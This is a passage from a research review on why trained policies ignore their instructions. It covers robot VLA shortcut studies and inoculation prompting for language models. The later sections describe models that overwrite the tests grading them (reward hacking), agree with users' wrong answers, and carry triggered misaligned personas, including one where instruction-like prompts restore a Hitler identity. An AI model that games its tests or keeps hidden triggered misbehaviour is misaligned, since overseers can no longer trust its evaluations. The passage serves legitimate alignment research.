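The same demonstrations produced shortcut rates from 0% to 100%, so the data alone don't determine whether a policy ignores its instructions. Of the VLMs that Gerigk and colleagues tried in SmolVLA, the one with the best general benchmark scores still produced a policy with a high shortcut rate. Earlier training on actions seems to matter more than the VLM's benchmark scores. In a second simulator, where the background colour was the misleading cue, SmolVLA never took the shortcut, but the variant with the untrained action component always did.

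SmolVLA had a shortcut rate of zero, but in nine out of ten crossed episodes it neither completed the instructed task nor attempted the other one. In the kitchen example, SmolVLA would be the arm that drops the bowl, while π0 would be the arm that skilfully carries it to the wrong place. Developers need both the success rate and the shortcut rate to distinguish these two failures.

Gerigk and colleagues also looked for signs of the shortcut inside the network. For a crossed input x, let h(x) be the average internal state from which the model produces its first actions. Let c_task be the average state for the training pair with the same instruction, and c_cue the average for the training pair with the same camera angle. The action margin is

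m(x) = (distance from h(x) to c_task − distance from h(x) to c_cue) / (distance from c_task to c_cue).

The margin ranges from −1, when the state matches the instructed task, to +1, when it matches the cue. If the state h(x) is 8 units from c_task and 2 from c_cue, and c_task and c_cue are 10 units apart, the margin is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6, which suggests a shortcut. Across 21 combinations of model and camera difference, the margin had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the shortcut rate. Developers can calculate the margin without running the robot, but they must already suspect a particular cue to construct the crossed inputs.

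The researchers blocked the action component's access to the image or the instruction, one layer at a time, to find where the cue takes effect. In the early layers, visual information pushed the internal state towards the cue in all the models examined. In later layers, the instruction could pull it back, most strongly in SmolVLA. In models prone to shortcuts, this correction was weak or went the wrong way.

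Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, ran the opposite test by keeping the instruction and changing the image. They trained a policy on short movements in a named direction, such as up or down, and checked whether its predicted movement went in the instructed direction. It did in 98% of 100 cases with the right image, 63% with no image, and 66% with an unrelated image from the same scene. With an image from the opposite movement, the figure fell to 35%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

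The policy was never trained on blank images, which may explain part of the first drop. The result with the opposite image is better evidence that the policy relied on the image. But a policy that followed only the image would have scored close to zero, so either the instruction or the robot's joint positions, neither of which changed, still had some influence.

### Rewarding actions that reveal the instruction

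Lian and colleagues try to make the instruction matter by adding a term to the training objective. The term compares the probability of the recorded action with and without the instruction. By Bayes' rule,

log π(a | v, ℓ) − log p(a | v) = log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v).

The left side is zero for a policy that ignores the instruction. The right side measures how much seeing the action helps in guessing the instruction.

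In the original kitchen recordings, an observer who sees the lamp on would assign the drawer a probability of 0.9. If the arm then heads for the drawer, the right side is log(1/0.9), or about 0.1. If it heads for the stove, the right side is log(1/0.1), or about 2.3. Each of the few runs where the lamp is misleading counts over twenty times as much as a run where it is right. If the lamp is always right, every run scores zero, so the term rewards none of them.

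To implement this, Lian and colleagues add 64 trainable tokens that collect information for the action component. Each token in the network can use only what comes before it. In one pass, the new tokens come after the instruction and can use it. In the other, they come before it and can use only the images. The extra term rewards the tokens in the second pass for making the instruction easier to predict. This departs from the derivation, because tokens computed only from the images can't, in principle, add any information about the instruction that the images lack. The theory therefore doesn't fully explain why the method works.

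Adding the tokens and the new objective raised success on SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 66.5%, while adding the tokens alone raised it to only 57.5%. On a real arm that had to pick out one of four vegetables recorded in the same scene, success rose from 59.2% to 80.8% over 120 trials. Neither comparison measured how often the robot reached for the wrong object, so better handling may account for part of the gain.

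### Making the visual cue harder to use

Task scrubbing, the remedy of Gerigk and colleagues, weakens the link between the image and the task. During training, a small classifier tries to identify the task from the image features before they are combined with the instruction. The classifier learns in the normal way, but its training signal reaches the visual part of the network with the sign reversed. The visual part therefore changes in whatever way makes the classifier worse. The total loss is

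action loss + w × classification loss,

where w sets the strength of the effect.

With scrubbing, π0's shortcut rate in the camera-angle test fell from 99% to 0%, and its success on crossed pairs rose from 0% to 48%, with almost no loss on the training pairs. SmolVLA had no shortcuts to remove, but its success on crossed pairs still rose from 10% to 73%. On a real robot, the variant with the older VLM had learned to choose between two targets by the colour of a cup and a towel in the background. It took this shortcut in every crossed trial without scrubbing and succeeded in every one with scrubbing, though each condition had only one training run.

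The method was less reliable for π0.5. In one of its three training runs, the shortcut rate stayed at about 90%, and average success on the training pairs fell from 66% to 45%.

Scrubbing doesn't erase the cue, since classifiers trained afterwards could still identify the task from the image features. Gerigk and colleagues think the features kept shifting during training while the words stayed the same, which made the instruction the easier signal to use. For comparison, they penalised the action component for attending to images. By their measure, this made the internal state depend far more on the instruction than on the cue, but π0 still took the shortcut in 68% of crossed episodes. Such a measure can therefore improve much more than the behaviour it is meant to track.

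Scrubbing requires a task label for every recording, and the experiments covered only two tasks at a time. The researchers also chose w separately for each model from the results of crossed tests. A developer who doesn't know which cue the policy is using can't choose w this way, and Gerigk and colleagues say there is still no method for choosing it from ordinary tests.

### Learning from images and words separately

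*APT* keeps the cloning objective but changes the order of training. In many VLAs, a separate network called the action expert turns the VLM's features into movements, and it starts from random weights. *APT* argues that this network soon learns to rely on the images, which predict most actions, and that its error signals then damage the VLM's ability to process language. It therefore first trains the action expert on images alone, with the VLM fixed. The second stage adds the instructions, when the action expert can already generate movements and further improvement has to come largely from the words. The possible improvement is still at most ε, however, so this order can't create a reason to use the instruction where the scene always determines the task.

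In a simulated pick-and-place test, two-stage training raised the same network's success from 88% to 98% with familiar objects and from 56% to 84% with unfamiliar ones. The target in each scene was random, so even without two-stage training the network must have used its instructions to reach 88%. The larger gain with unfamiliar objects probably came more from understanding new words and objects better than from no longer relying on a visual shortcut.

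LIBERO-PRO, a modified version of LIBERO, tests for shortcuts more directly. One change swaps the objects' positions without changing the instruction. Another has the instruction name a different object in the same scene. The table shows success rates from *APT*, averaged over the four suites.

| | Objects in swapped positions | Instruction names another object |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 21% | 1% |
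| LangForce | 7% | 21% |
| APT | 27% | 28% |

LangForce, Lian and colleagues' method, did much better than π0.5 when the instruction changed but worse when the objects moved. *APT* suggests that LangForce relies so heavily on language that it adapts poorly to a new layout. The models differ in both earlier training data and method, so the table compares whole systems rather than methods alone. Even the best model failed more than 70% of the time.

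Lin and colleagues withheld images, rather than words, at the start of training. They cut 9,560 robot recordings into 33,116 short segments and gave each a description of the movement, such as lowering an object. The policy first learned to predict these movements from the description and the robot's position, then learned to use images.

To isolate the effect of hiding the images, the researchers also pretrained on the same segments with the images restored. On MetaWorld, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, average success was 69.7% with no pretraining on the segments, 79.8% with images, 83.0% without images and 87.5% with a mixture of both. The gap between pretraining with and without images was larger on a real arm, which had to press one of four buttons, put a book in one of three places or set a drink in one of nine. The starting scene didn't reveal the target in any of these tasks.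 Success was 48.3% after pretraining with images and 81.7% without them, over 60 trials each.

These gains fit Xie and Alanwar's explanation, since pretraining without images gives the instruction a head start. *APT* is harder to reconcile with it, because its first stage gives the images a head start instead. Protecting the VLM from damage doesn't seem to be the full explanation either, since *APT* found no clear overall gain when it blocked the action expert's error signals from reaching the VLM but left out the first stage.

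A crossed test of both methods on the same data would help explain why they work. Lin and colleagues showed that their policy moved in the instructed direction in 95% of cases when its joint positions came from the opposite movement. But they ran that test with the images hidden, before the policy had learned to use them, and did not report whether a conflicting image could still mislead the policy afterwards.

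## Can a policy use its task input and still pursue the wrong goal?

Suppose the kitchen arm passes the crossed tests, taking the bowl to the stove or the drawer as instructed whether the lamp is on or off. Someone then moves the stove half a metre along the counter. Told to put the bowl on the stove, the arm puts it down where the stove used to be. The arm did use the instruction, since asking for the drawer would have sent it elsewhere. But the stove stood in the same place in all fifty stove recordings, so "stove" could mean the appliance or the place, and the arm wrongly learned that it meant the place.

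Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, describe these two meanings as two kinds of policy. A grounded policy finds the object that the instruction ℓ refers to in the current scene and acts on its position. An instruction-keyed lookup instead finds

k(ℓ) = the training instruction most similar to ℓ

and performs the behaviour that the recordings pair with k(ℓ). Both policies make the same movements in the recorded scenes, so they have the same cloning loss. A lookup also uses all the information in the instruction, so the crossed test with the lamp doesn't reveal it.

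### Benchmarks that move the target

The standard LIBERO tests don't reveal this problem because their scenes nearly duplicate the training scenes. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that only the starting positions differ, by amounts too small to see. Its benchmark makes larger changes to the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the surroundings. Models that succeeded over 90% of the time on the original tasks failed almost completely when positions or tasks changed. OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded once the target was moved more than 0.2 of the simulator's length units, and π0.5 failed beyond about 0.4. When the researchers replaced a bottle of salad dressing with alphabet soup, the arm grasped the soup, and when they removed the bottle altogether, it closed its gripper on empty air.

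*LIBERO-Plus* varies seven factors, including the camera and the arm's starting posture. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97% to 60% when the camera was moved and to 37% with a new starting posture, but only to 92% with a new background. Several models did well with extra objects on the table but much worse when the target was moved. The paper concludes that they had learned where targets usually are, not how to recognise them.

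It also found that rewording the instruction did relatively little harm. This result is hard to interpret because a reworded instruction requires the same action, so a policy could succeed by understanding the words, ignoring them or looking up a memorised behaviour. Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish nuisance changes, which leave the right action unchanged, from counterfactual changes, which require a different one. They tested π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7 on LIBERO-PRO. In every suite, both models scored at least 42 percentage points lower after counterfactual changes than on the original tasks.

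Scores on changed tasks may also depend on the benchmark's software. After Chen and colleagues corrected how LIBERO-PRO delivers instructions to the policy, π0.5 completed about 26% of the changed tasks, averaged over the four suites, whereas *APT* had reported 1%. The two papers' scores are much closer on swapped positions (27% and 21%), so the correction may explain much of the difference on changed tasks.

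### Where six policies reached

A robot arm may return to a familiar place because of the scene or because of the instruction. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* separates these explanations by recording where the gripper first closes. In its position test, the requested object swaps places with another object while the instruction stays the same. Five of the six VLAs closed the gripper at the object's old place in 796 of 800 episodes and never on the object itself. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

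This test can't show why the arm went back, because the scene's usual task and the instruction both lead to the same old location. The second test therefore keeps the scene but changes the instruction to name a different object in it. Each object is the target in one LIBERO task and part of the background in others, so the arm might go to any of three places. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which the gripper first closed at each.

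| | Place of the scene's usual target | Requested object's place in its own training task | Requested object |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 84 | 15 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 2 | 96 | 0 |
| π0 | 0 | 99 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 18 | 79 | 1 |

The first three models show a scene shortcut, in which the arm does the scene's usual task regardless of the request. The π models show an instruction shortcut, in which the request sends the arm to a memorised place. Success rates would be close to zero in both cases, even though the π models clearly used their instructions. SmolVLA never took the camera-angle shortcut in Gerigk and colleagues' experiments, so the kind of failure depends on the training data and the test as well as the model.

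Chen and colleagues found the same pattern by watching 381 runs of π0.5 after targeted changes to the scene or the instruction. The arm repeated the original task in 52% of the runs and performed another task from the demonstrations in 15%. It followed the changed requirement, at least approximately, in 27%, and its movements became incoherent in only 4%.

When the researchers moved a target by 10 centimetres, the arm followed it, so it was not simply replaying a fixed sequence of movements. In nine trials, they swapped two objects and also shifted them slightly. Each time, the arm went to the wrong object, the one now near the target's old place, but used vision to adjust its grasp to that object's exact position.

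### Two routes from the instruction to the arm

When an arm returns to the old place, the policy may have no information about where the object is now, or it may have the information and not use it. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* looked for this information in the networks' attention weights, which measure how much information each token in a transformer takes from each of the other tokens. It measured how strongly the words for an object attended to each patch of the camera image.

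After a wine bottle was moved, the share of π0.5's attention from the words "wine bottle" that went to its new position rose from 0% to 30%. Averaged over nine moved objects, π0.5's attention to the object was 6.4 times the image average, compared with 0.8 times in π0. π0.5, π0 and π0-FAST all started from the same vision-language model, whose attention also follows moved objects. π0 and π0-FAST had lost this ability by the end of their general robot training, before fine-tuning on LIBERO.

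Attention alone doesn't show that the location affects the arm's movements. The researchers therefore blocked two routes by which an instruction can reach the action tokens, from which π0.5 generates its movements:

- On the grounding pathway, image tokens take in the instruction, and the action tokens then read the image tokens.
- On the direct pathway, the action tokens read the instruction themselves.

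Blocking one route leaves the other open and doesn't change the images or the words. The table gives the position test results for π0.5 as episodes out of 200.

| | Reached the moved object | Closed at its old place | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Grounding pathway blocked | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct pathway blocked | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both blocked | 4 | 86 | 8 |

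In two of the five tasks, the swap put the requested object where another task's target usually stands. The first column leaves out reaches in those two tasks, because the policy could have been reaching for a memorised position. The last column includes all five tasks, so it can be higher than the first.

The grounding pathway was already guiding the arm, since blocking it eliminated all 29 reaches, while the direct pathway pulled the arm towards the object's old position. In the original scenes, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct pathway blocked. The object's current and memorised positions are the same in those scenes, so the training data did little to reduce π0.5's reliance on the memorised position. In π0, blocking either pathway alone produced no reaches to the moved object under the strict count, which is consistent with its weak attention to the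 object.

A further test gave the two pathways different instructions. In one task, the image tokens received the usual request for orange juice while the action tokens received the instruction for another object. In 16 of 50 episodes, the gripper closed at that other object's location from training. It never did so when the action tokens received the usual request or no instruction.

The two pathways are not fully separate. The instruction tokens on the direct pathway already contain information from the image, and the image alone may be enough to send the arm to a familiar place. This may be why the gripper still closed at the old place in 86 episodes when both pathways were blocked.

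### Strengthening one pathway and suppressing the other

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* turns these blocks into a correction called Pathway-Separated Guidance, which needs no retraining. π0.5 starts from random noise and refines it into movements in ten steps. At each step, the network predicts a velocity v, the direction and amount by which to change the current draft. The method also calculates the velocity with each pathway blocked. For the grounding pathway, it hides only the object names from the main camera's image tokens. The differences give each pathway's contribution:

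v_g = v − (v with the grounding pathway blocked)

v_d = v − (v with the direct pathway blocked)

corrected velocity = v + 5v_g − v_d

For example, suppose positive numbers point towards the moved object and negative numbers towards its old place. Let v be −1, the grounding contribution +0.3 and the direct contribution −1. The corrected velocity is

−1 + 5 × 0.3 + 1 = 1.5,

so the arm now heads for the object.

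An earlier method, counterfactual action guidance (CAG), from *When Vision Overrides Language*, strengthens the whole instruction instead. It compares the action predicted with the instruction to one predicted from images alone, and enlarges the difference:

corrected action = image-only action + 1.5 × (full action − image-only action).

If the two contributions in the example add up, the image-only value is −1 − 0.3 + 1 = −0.3. CAG then gives −0.3 + 1.5 × (−0.7) = −1.35, which sends the arm to the old place even more strongly. Similarly, for the alphabet soup in the position test, CAG reduced π0.5's reaches from 21 to 5 of 50, and most of the first closes were on the butter that now stood in the soup's old place.

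On the Object suite with swapped positions, the unmodified π0.5 reached the requested object in 22.0% of episodes and completed the task in 16.6%. With Pathway-Separated Guidance, it reached the object in 52.6% and completed the task in 40.8%. Success on the original LIBERO tasks fell from 96.7% to 95.2%, whereas CAG reduced it to 87.7%. The researchers chose the weights 5 and 1 on a set of development tasks that overlapped with the evaluation. On episodes that shared neither a task nor a starting state with that set, the method still doubled the success rate, from 13.9% to 28.2%.

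The method can only amplify a link between words and objects that the policy already has. It raised reaches for the milk from 0 to 46 of 50 but didn't increase reaches for the barbecue sauce, whose name didn't draw attention to the right bottle. On π0, it produced only 6 reaches in 500 episodes.

Reaching the right object doesn't guarantee success either. In the Goal suite, when objects had moved more than 30 centimetres, the arm reached the right object 50% of the time with the method, up from 24%. Replacing the network's grounding contribution with a push in the true direction raised this to 81%, but the arm still completed only 18% of the tasks. At such distances, it often lacked the skill to finish the task after reaching the object.

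### When the input sets only part of the goal

An instruction may be clear and the policy may use it correctly, but it can still leave part of the goal open. Suppose the stove has two burners, and the kitchen operators used the back one in the evening and the front one during the day. "Put the bowl on the stove" doesn't settle which burner to use, so the arm may choose by the lamp. This can be written as

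π(a | s, z) = Σ p(g | s, z) π(a | s, g), summed over the possible goals g.

If the task input z fully determines the goal, p(g | s, z) is 1 for the same goal in every scene. Otherwise, features of the scene s influence the choice.

Dorn and colleagues call this implicit goal conditioning, and tentatively use it to explain the mixed goals of the agents described earlier. They tried to identify which features of the environment led to which goal, but often could not explain an agent's choice, so the idea should be treated as a hypothesis. A direct test would keep z fixed, vary one feature of the scene at a time and see whether the mixture of goals changes.

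An experiment by Chen and colleagues offers indirect support. During runs of π0.5, they replaced the internal state that the action tokens read with one from another task. The arm then finished nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 runs, compared with 0 of 200 without the replacement. The inserted state combined the other task's images and instruction, so both may have contributed to the change of target. The arm never completed the other task, probably in part because it no longer had an up-to-date view of the scene.

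### Diagnosing a wrong destination

One kitchen setup can distinguish between several explanations. Developers turn the lamp on, as it usually was in the drawer recordings, move the stove, and put a black tray of the same size elsewhere on the counter. They then tell the policy to put the bowl on the stove, and repeat the test many times with the stove and the tray in different places.

| Where the bowl usually goes | Most likely explanation |
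|---|---|
| To the drawer | The scene overrides the input |
| To the stove's old place | The input retrieves a memorised behaviour |
| To the tray, wherever it is | Training has tied the input to a proxy |
| To the stove, but not when the request uses unfamiliar words | The input is new to the policy |

In the third row, the arm has learned that "stove" means "large black rectangle". It would pass an ordinary position test, because it finds the real stove wherever someone puts it, as long as there is no other large black rectangle. Ramanauskas and Şimşek studied agents that had a similar weakness because they detected their goal through a single colour channel.

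For the last row, developers need to check that the arm can do the task when the request uses familiar words. If the goal is new, there may be no familiar request to compare with. Zhou and colleagues describe a model that could put a bowl on a stove and turn the stove on, but failed when one instruction asked for both.

If the scene overrides the instruction, giving the instruction more influence should help. *When Vision Overrides Language* tested this by requesting unusual but feasible tasks in familiar LIBERO scenes. Using a separately trained image-only model for comparison, CAG raised the share of episodes in which π0.5 touched the requested object from 30.8% to 46.3%. For OpenVLA-OFT, the share rose only from 4.7% to 11.3%, possibly because its instructions had so little effect that there was little to amplify. Weakening the scene's influence by removing the object involved in its usual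 task also helped, raising the average success of three VLAs from 20% to 40%.

If the instruction retrieves a memorised behaviour, amplifying all of the instruction's influence can make the arm return to the old place more often, as it did with the soup. To avoid this, developers would need to strengthen the grounding pathway separately, which is possible only if the policy still has a usable one.

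If the policy has learned to associate "stove" with any large black rectangle, strengthening the instruction's influence would send the arm to a large black tray more reliably. Pathway-Separated Guidance probably wouldn't help, because the policy links the word to the wrong visual feature. Ordinary tests might even show an improvement, since the stove is usually the only large black rectangle in the kitchen.

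The effect of strengthening a new input depends on how the policy interprets the new words. *When Vision Overrides Language* tested π0.5 on requests that named objects absent from the LIBERO fine-tuning data. CAG with the image-only model raised the share of episodes in which π0.5 touched the right object from 20.7% to 36.4%, but success rose only from 6.9% to 10.3%. The model had probably learned something about the objects in earlier training, but it rarely finished the task.

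If the policy treats a new request as a familiar one, giving the task input more influence would make it perform the wrong task more reliably. Chen and colleagues examined 45 runs in which a changed instruction led π0.5 to perform a different demonstrated task. They compared the network's internal state for the changed instruction with its states for the ten training instructions. In 34 of the 45 runs, the closest match was the task the arm performed. Comparing only the words of the instructions identified that task in 22 runs. So if "sink" is closer to "drawer" than to "stove" inside the network, the kitchen arm may put the bowl in the drawer when asked to put it in the sink.

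## How do training instructions shape what a language model learns from demonstrations?

A language model trained by supervised fine-tuning is a conditioned policy, with the prompt as its task input. Unlike the kitchen arm's instruction, the prompt supplies the scene as well as the task. Many prompts begin with a system prompt, a standing instruction from the developer. Most models have already learned from a vast amount of text what such instructions mean.

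Demonstrations often contain something the developers don't want. Suppose each prompt in a programming dataset includes a test, and every answer cheats by returning the value the test expects instead of solving the problem. The answers also teach useful things, such as how to write valid Python. If the prompts only ask for a solution, the model learns to cheat whenever someone asks for a solution. If the prompts ask for cheating instead, the same answers fit both "always cheat" and "cheat when asked". Both rules give the same training loss, because every prompt includes the request to cheat.

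The kitchen arm had a similar ambiguity by accident, but here the developers create it on purpose, to change how the model generalises.

### Asking for the fault

Inoculation prompting uses this ambiguity to keep a model from acquiring an unwanted trait:

1. The developers identify the trait in the demonstrations and write an instruction that asks for it.
2. They add the instruction to the training prompts and leave the answers as they are.
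3. They fine-tune the model in the usual way.
4. They drop the instruction when the model is in use.

Two groups published the method in October 2025. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested it on four tasks in *Inoculation Prompting*. In the programming task, every training answer cheated, and the inoculation instruction asked for code that passes the given test but fails on other inputs. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote correct code more often than it had before fine-tuning. It had probably learned code syntax and instruction-following from the cheating answers.

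The other tasks involved subtler faults:

- *Restaurant reviews.* In training, reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 0 to 2. The test reversed this pattern. An instruction that described the pattern recovered most of the accuracy that ordinary fine-tuning had lost, while one about food or shoe size did much worse.
- *Greatest common divisors.* The user always proposed the right answer, so the model learned to agree with users. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made it agree with wrong answers less often, but changing "behave" to "respond" removed much of the benefit. Instructions to praise the user reduced the praise but not the agreement.
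- *Online arguments.* The model learned from persuasive but abusive replies. Four of the five instructions that asked for abuse lowered its harassment score, compared with a model that received a safety instruction only after training.

In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered unrelated questions in English, often in capitals. When the prompts instead included an instruction about capitals, the model answered in Spanish with ordinary capitalisation. In a dataset that was half Spanish and half French, they added the Spanish instruction only to the Spanish half, and the trained model reliably answered in French.

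They also used the method against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow fault, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Training with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this effect for three datasets, including one that contained only odd tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow behaviours, including writing insecure code, which the prompt hadn't described.

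### How much carries over to other prompts

Wichers and colleagues sketch a simple model of these results. Let T(M, C) be how strongly model M shows a trait under prompt C, for example the percentage of its answers that cheat. Write M₀ for the model before fine-tuning, M₁ for the inoculated model, C₀ for a neutral prompt and Cₛ for a prompt with the inoculation instruction. The parameter k is the share of the change under the training prompt that also appears under the neutral one:

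k = [T(M₁, C₀) − T(M₀, C₀)] / [T(M₁, Cₛ) − T(M₀, Cₛ)].

If training succeeds fully, T(M₁, Cₛ) equals T\*, the level of the trait in the demonstrations. Therefore

T(M₁, C₀) = T(M₀, C₀) + k · [T\* − T(M₀, Cₛ)].

The bracketed term is how much the model still has to learn when the prompt already includes the instruction. Suppose all the demonstrations cheat, and the original model never cheats under a neutral prompt but cheats 70% of the time when told to. Training with the instruction to cheat then has to add only 30 percentage points. Suppose also that the original model writes valid Python 40% of the time under any prompt, and that training on the demonstrations raises this to 90%. The table shows what the formula predicts under a neutral prompt.

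| Training prompt | k | Cheating | Valid Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 | 100% | 90% |
| Asks for cheating | 1 | 30% | 90% |
| Irrelevant instruction | 0.5 | 50% | 65% |
| Asks for cheating | 0.5 | 15% | 65% |

With k = 1, inoculation removes most of the cheating and keeps everything else. A lower k also reduces cheating, but it reduces the useful skill too.

The formula suggests that the best instructions elicit the trait most strongly before fine-tuning and have little effect on the wanted traits. Across four settings, the correlation between how strongly an instruction elicited the trait and how well it worked ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. In a toy test with GPT-4.1 mini, Wichers and colleagues estimated k for 32 combinations of trait, instruction and training data, and found that k was consistently close to 1, though slightly lower for large changes.

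The same test shows why the instruction should affect only one trait. When the demonstrations were playful and brief, asking for brevity during training meant the model learned almost none of the brevity but nearly all of the playfulness. When they were empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness also prevented the model from learning empathy, because playful answers tend to be empathetic.

### Less to learn, or a habit tied to the prompt?

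Tan and colleagues think inoculation works because the instruction makes the unwanted answers less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. They suggest that emergent misalignment occurs because the model infers malicious intent from the data, and that the instruction accounts for this intent in advance. A project member gives a similar explanation in the discussion under *Inoculation prompting*, an online post announcing the two papers. In this account, the instruction makes the model behave worse than the demonstrations, so training does not strengthen a cheating persona.

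Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, argue that part of the effect comes from a lower k. Any fixed training prompt, even an arbitrary one, can tie what the model learns to that prompt, which they call conditionalisation. This would weaken both wanted and unwanted traits once the prompt is removed, as in the third row of the table.

The meaning of the instruction matters, so conditionalisation can't be the whole explanation. Irrelevant instructions such as "Answer in English" did poorly in experiments by Wichers and colleagues. Tan and colleagues wrote a placebo that resembled a working instruction about flawed code but didn't mention the flaw, and it didn't prevent emergent misalignment.

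Their most direct test changed what a prompt meant to the model without changing its wording. They first trained a model to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". They then fine-tuned it on answers in capitalised Spanish. "You are Bob" now reduced how much the model learned to answer in Spanish about as well as a direct instruction did, although it had not worked before the model learned to associate Bob with Spanish. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals, so a learned association isn't always enough.

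Riché and Warncke found conditionalisation in most of the seven set-ups they studied. Irrelevant system prompts, such as a fact about the planet Venus, often suppressed some of what the model would otherwise have learned, though not in the Spanish and capitals task. Inoculation instructions frequently suppressed the wanted trait along with the unwanted one. When the researchers rephrased the instruction in thousands of ways, so that the model couldn't rely on a fixed string of words, the wanted trait usually recovered, but the unwanted trait often did too. Rephrasing might also weaken genuine inoculation, so the researchers can't tell from this experiment how much each mechanism contributes. They conclude that the balance between them depends strongly on the set-up.

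Another way to tell the explanations apart is to put the instruction back after training. If the model had learned the trait in full but tied it to the instruction, the trait should return in full. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that part of the protection remained even with the instruction present, which suggests that the model had learned less of the trait during training. In that experiment, strong inoculation cut emergent misalignment in three 6.9-billion-parameter models from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and instructions that asked for the trait reduced misalignment more than placebos did.

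One result from Wichers and colleagues fits neither explanation in its simple form. The model in their main programming experiment had no earlier training in following instructions, and none of the inoculation instructions made it cheat before fine-tuning. The instructions therefore did not reduce how much the model had to learn, yet they worked, and much better than irrelevant ones. Riché and Warncke suggest that the model quickly links a relevant instruction to the trait it describes, which reduces the pressure to learn the trait in general. This would be a selective form of conditionalisation, with a lower k for the unwanted trait than for the others.

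### Partial protection in reinforcement learning

Developers would especially like to use inoculation against reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward instead of doing the intended task. Reward hacking usually arises in reinforcement learning, where the model trains on its own answers and the reward determines which answers become more likely. An inoculation instruction affects how soon and how often the model cheats, so it changes the training data as well as the prompt.

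In *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built a programming environment in which a small model could overwrite the tests that graded it. Without countermeasures, the trained model cheated on about 79% of problems. Inoculation gave modest protection that varied greatly between training runs, and the instruction that protected best also reduced programming performance most. It worked much better to penalise answers that a perfectly accurate monitor had flagged as cheating, though developers rarely have such a monitor.

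*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports similar results for programming tasks. After inoculated training, the cheating rate ranged from 23% to 45%, depending on the system prompt used in testing. A model trained without inoculation cheated 50% of the time when tested with the same system prompt used in its training.

By contrast, *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that inoculation almost eliminated cheating in an arithmetic task for two models. The models cheated nearly 100% of the time during training, when the prompt pointed out a loophole, and hardly ever once the experimenters removed that text. Inoculation may have worked better here because the instruction gave away the exact method of cheating, so the models had little left to discover. However, some of the instructions that Wong and colleagues tried also described the loophole, but those worked only partially.

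Inoculation may also suppress a fault without teaching the right behaviour. A model that no longer agrees with a user's wrong answer still has to supply the correct one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* rebuilt the task using greatest common divisor problems so that models couldn't succeed through shortcuts, and found that inoculated models rarely made genuine corrections.

### Words that bring the trait back

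If the model has learned to cheat when asked, users may be able to make it cheat by asking. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made two of six models more willing to follow instructions that requested the unwanted behaviour. Tan and colleagues could still elicit misaligned answers from inoculated models with short system prompts about code security that hadn't appeared in training.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models whose fine-tuning data led them to identify as Adolf Hitler. One version was trained with an inoculation instruction to answer personal questions as a well-known twentieth-century person might. Without a system prompt, the inoculated models never identified as Hitler. They did so 90% of the time when the instruction was restored, and some paraphrases with quite different wording also had a substantial effect. After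 training with another instruction, about adopting an unexpected character, even seemingly unrelated prompts could lead the model to identify as Hitler again.

Marking unwanted training examples with an invented word doesn't necessarily stop related words in a prompt from bringing out the unwanted behaviour. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, marked such examples with a special "quarantine" token. The resulting model had a misalignment score of 0.21 on familiar kinds of question. The score rose to 0.51 when the prompt mentioned a quarantine, and to 0.43 and 0.38 with the related words "simulation" and "sandbox".

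Researchers have proposed several ways to make the trait harder to reach:

- *Clean examples.* Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, mix in examples without the unwanted trait, under neutral, unrelated and opposite instructions. This is called stratified inoculation. The model then sees what to do when nobody asks for the fault, which ordinary inoculation leaves open.
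- *A password.* The same researchers add a password to the instruction, so that a deployed system can block it. In their tests, the correct password brought out the most misalignment, but some also appeared with a wrong password or none.
- *Temporary weights.* Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replace the instruction with a small set of frozen extra weights during training. Users can't type these, and they can help when a model refuses to act on a harmful instruction and so shows little of the trait that the instruction is meant to elicit.
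- *An untypeable token.* Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, add a new token to the vocabulary and teach the model its meaning with about a thousand pairs of answers, one with the trait and one without. They use the token as the whole inoculation instruction and delete it before release.

Africa and Holmes compared these methods on models of 27 to 32 billion parameters. After stratified inoculation on harmful advice or odd tastes, typing the English instruction made 12% to 32% of answers misaligned, wherever the comparison was informative. With the untypeable token, at most 8% were misaligned. Training the token's meaning was necessary. When they skipped this step and left the token as a copy of the word "thing", in two of the three models typing "thing" brought the trait back almost as strongly as the token did.

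The token hides the trait without removing it. When Africa and Holmes put the token back, the trait returned. For two of the models, an attacker with access to the weights could also find prompts that had a similar effect. The method failed on abusive replies and on agreement with wrong answers, partly because a trait can appear in a model's behaviour without any trigger.

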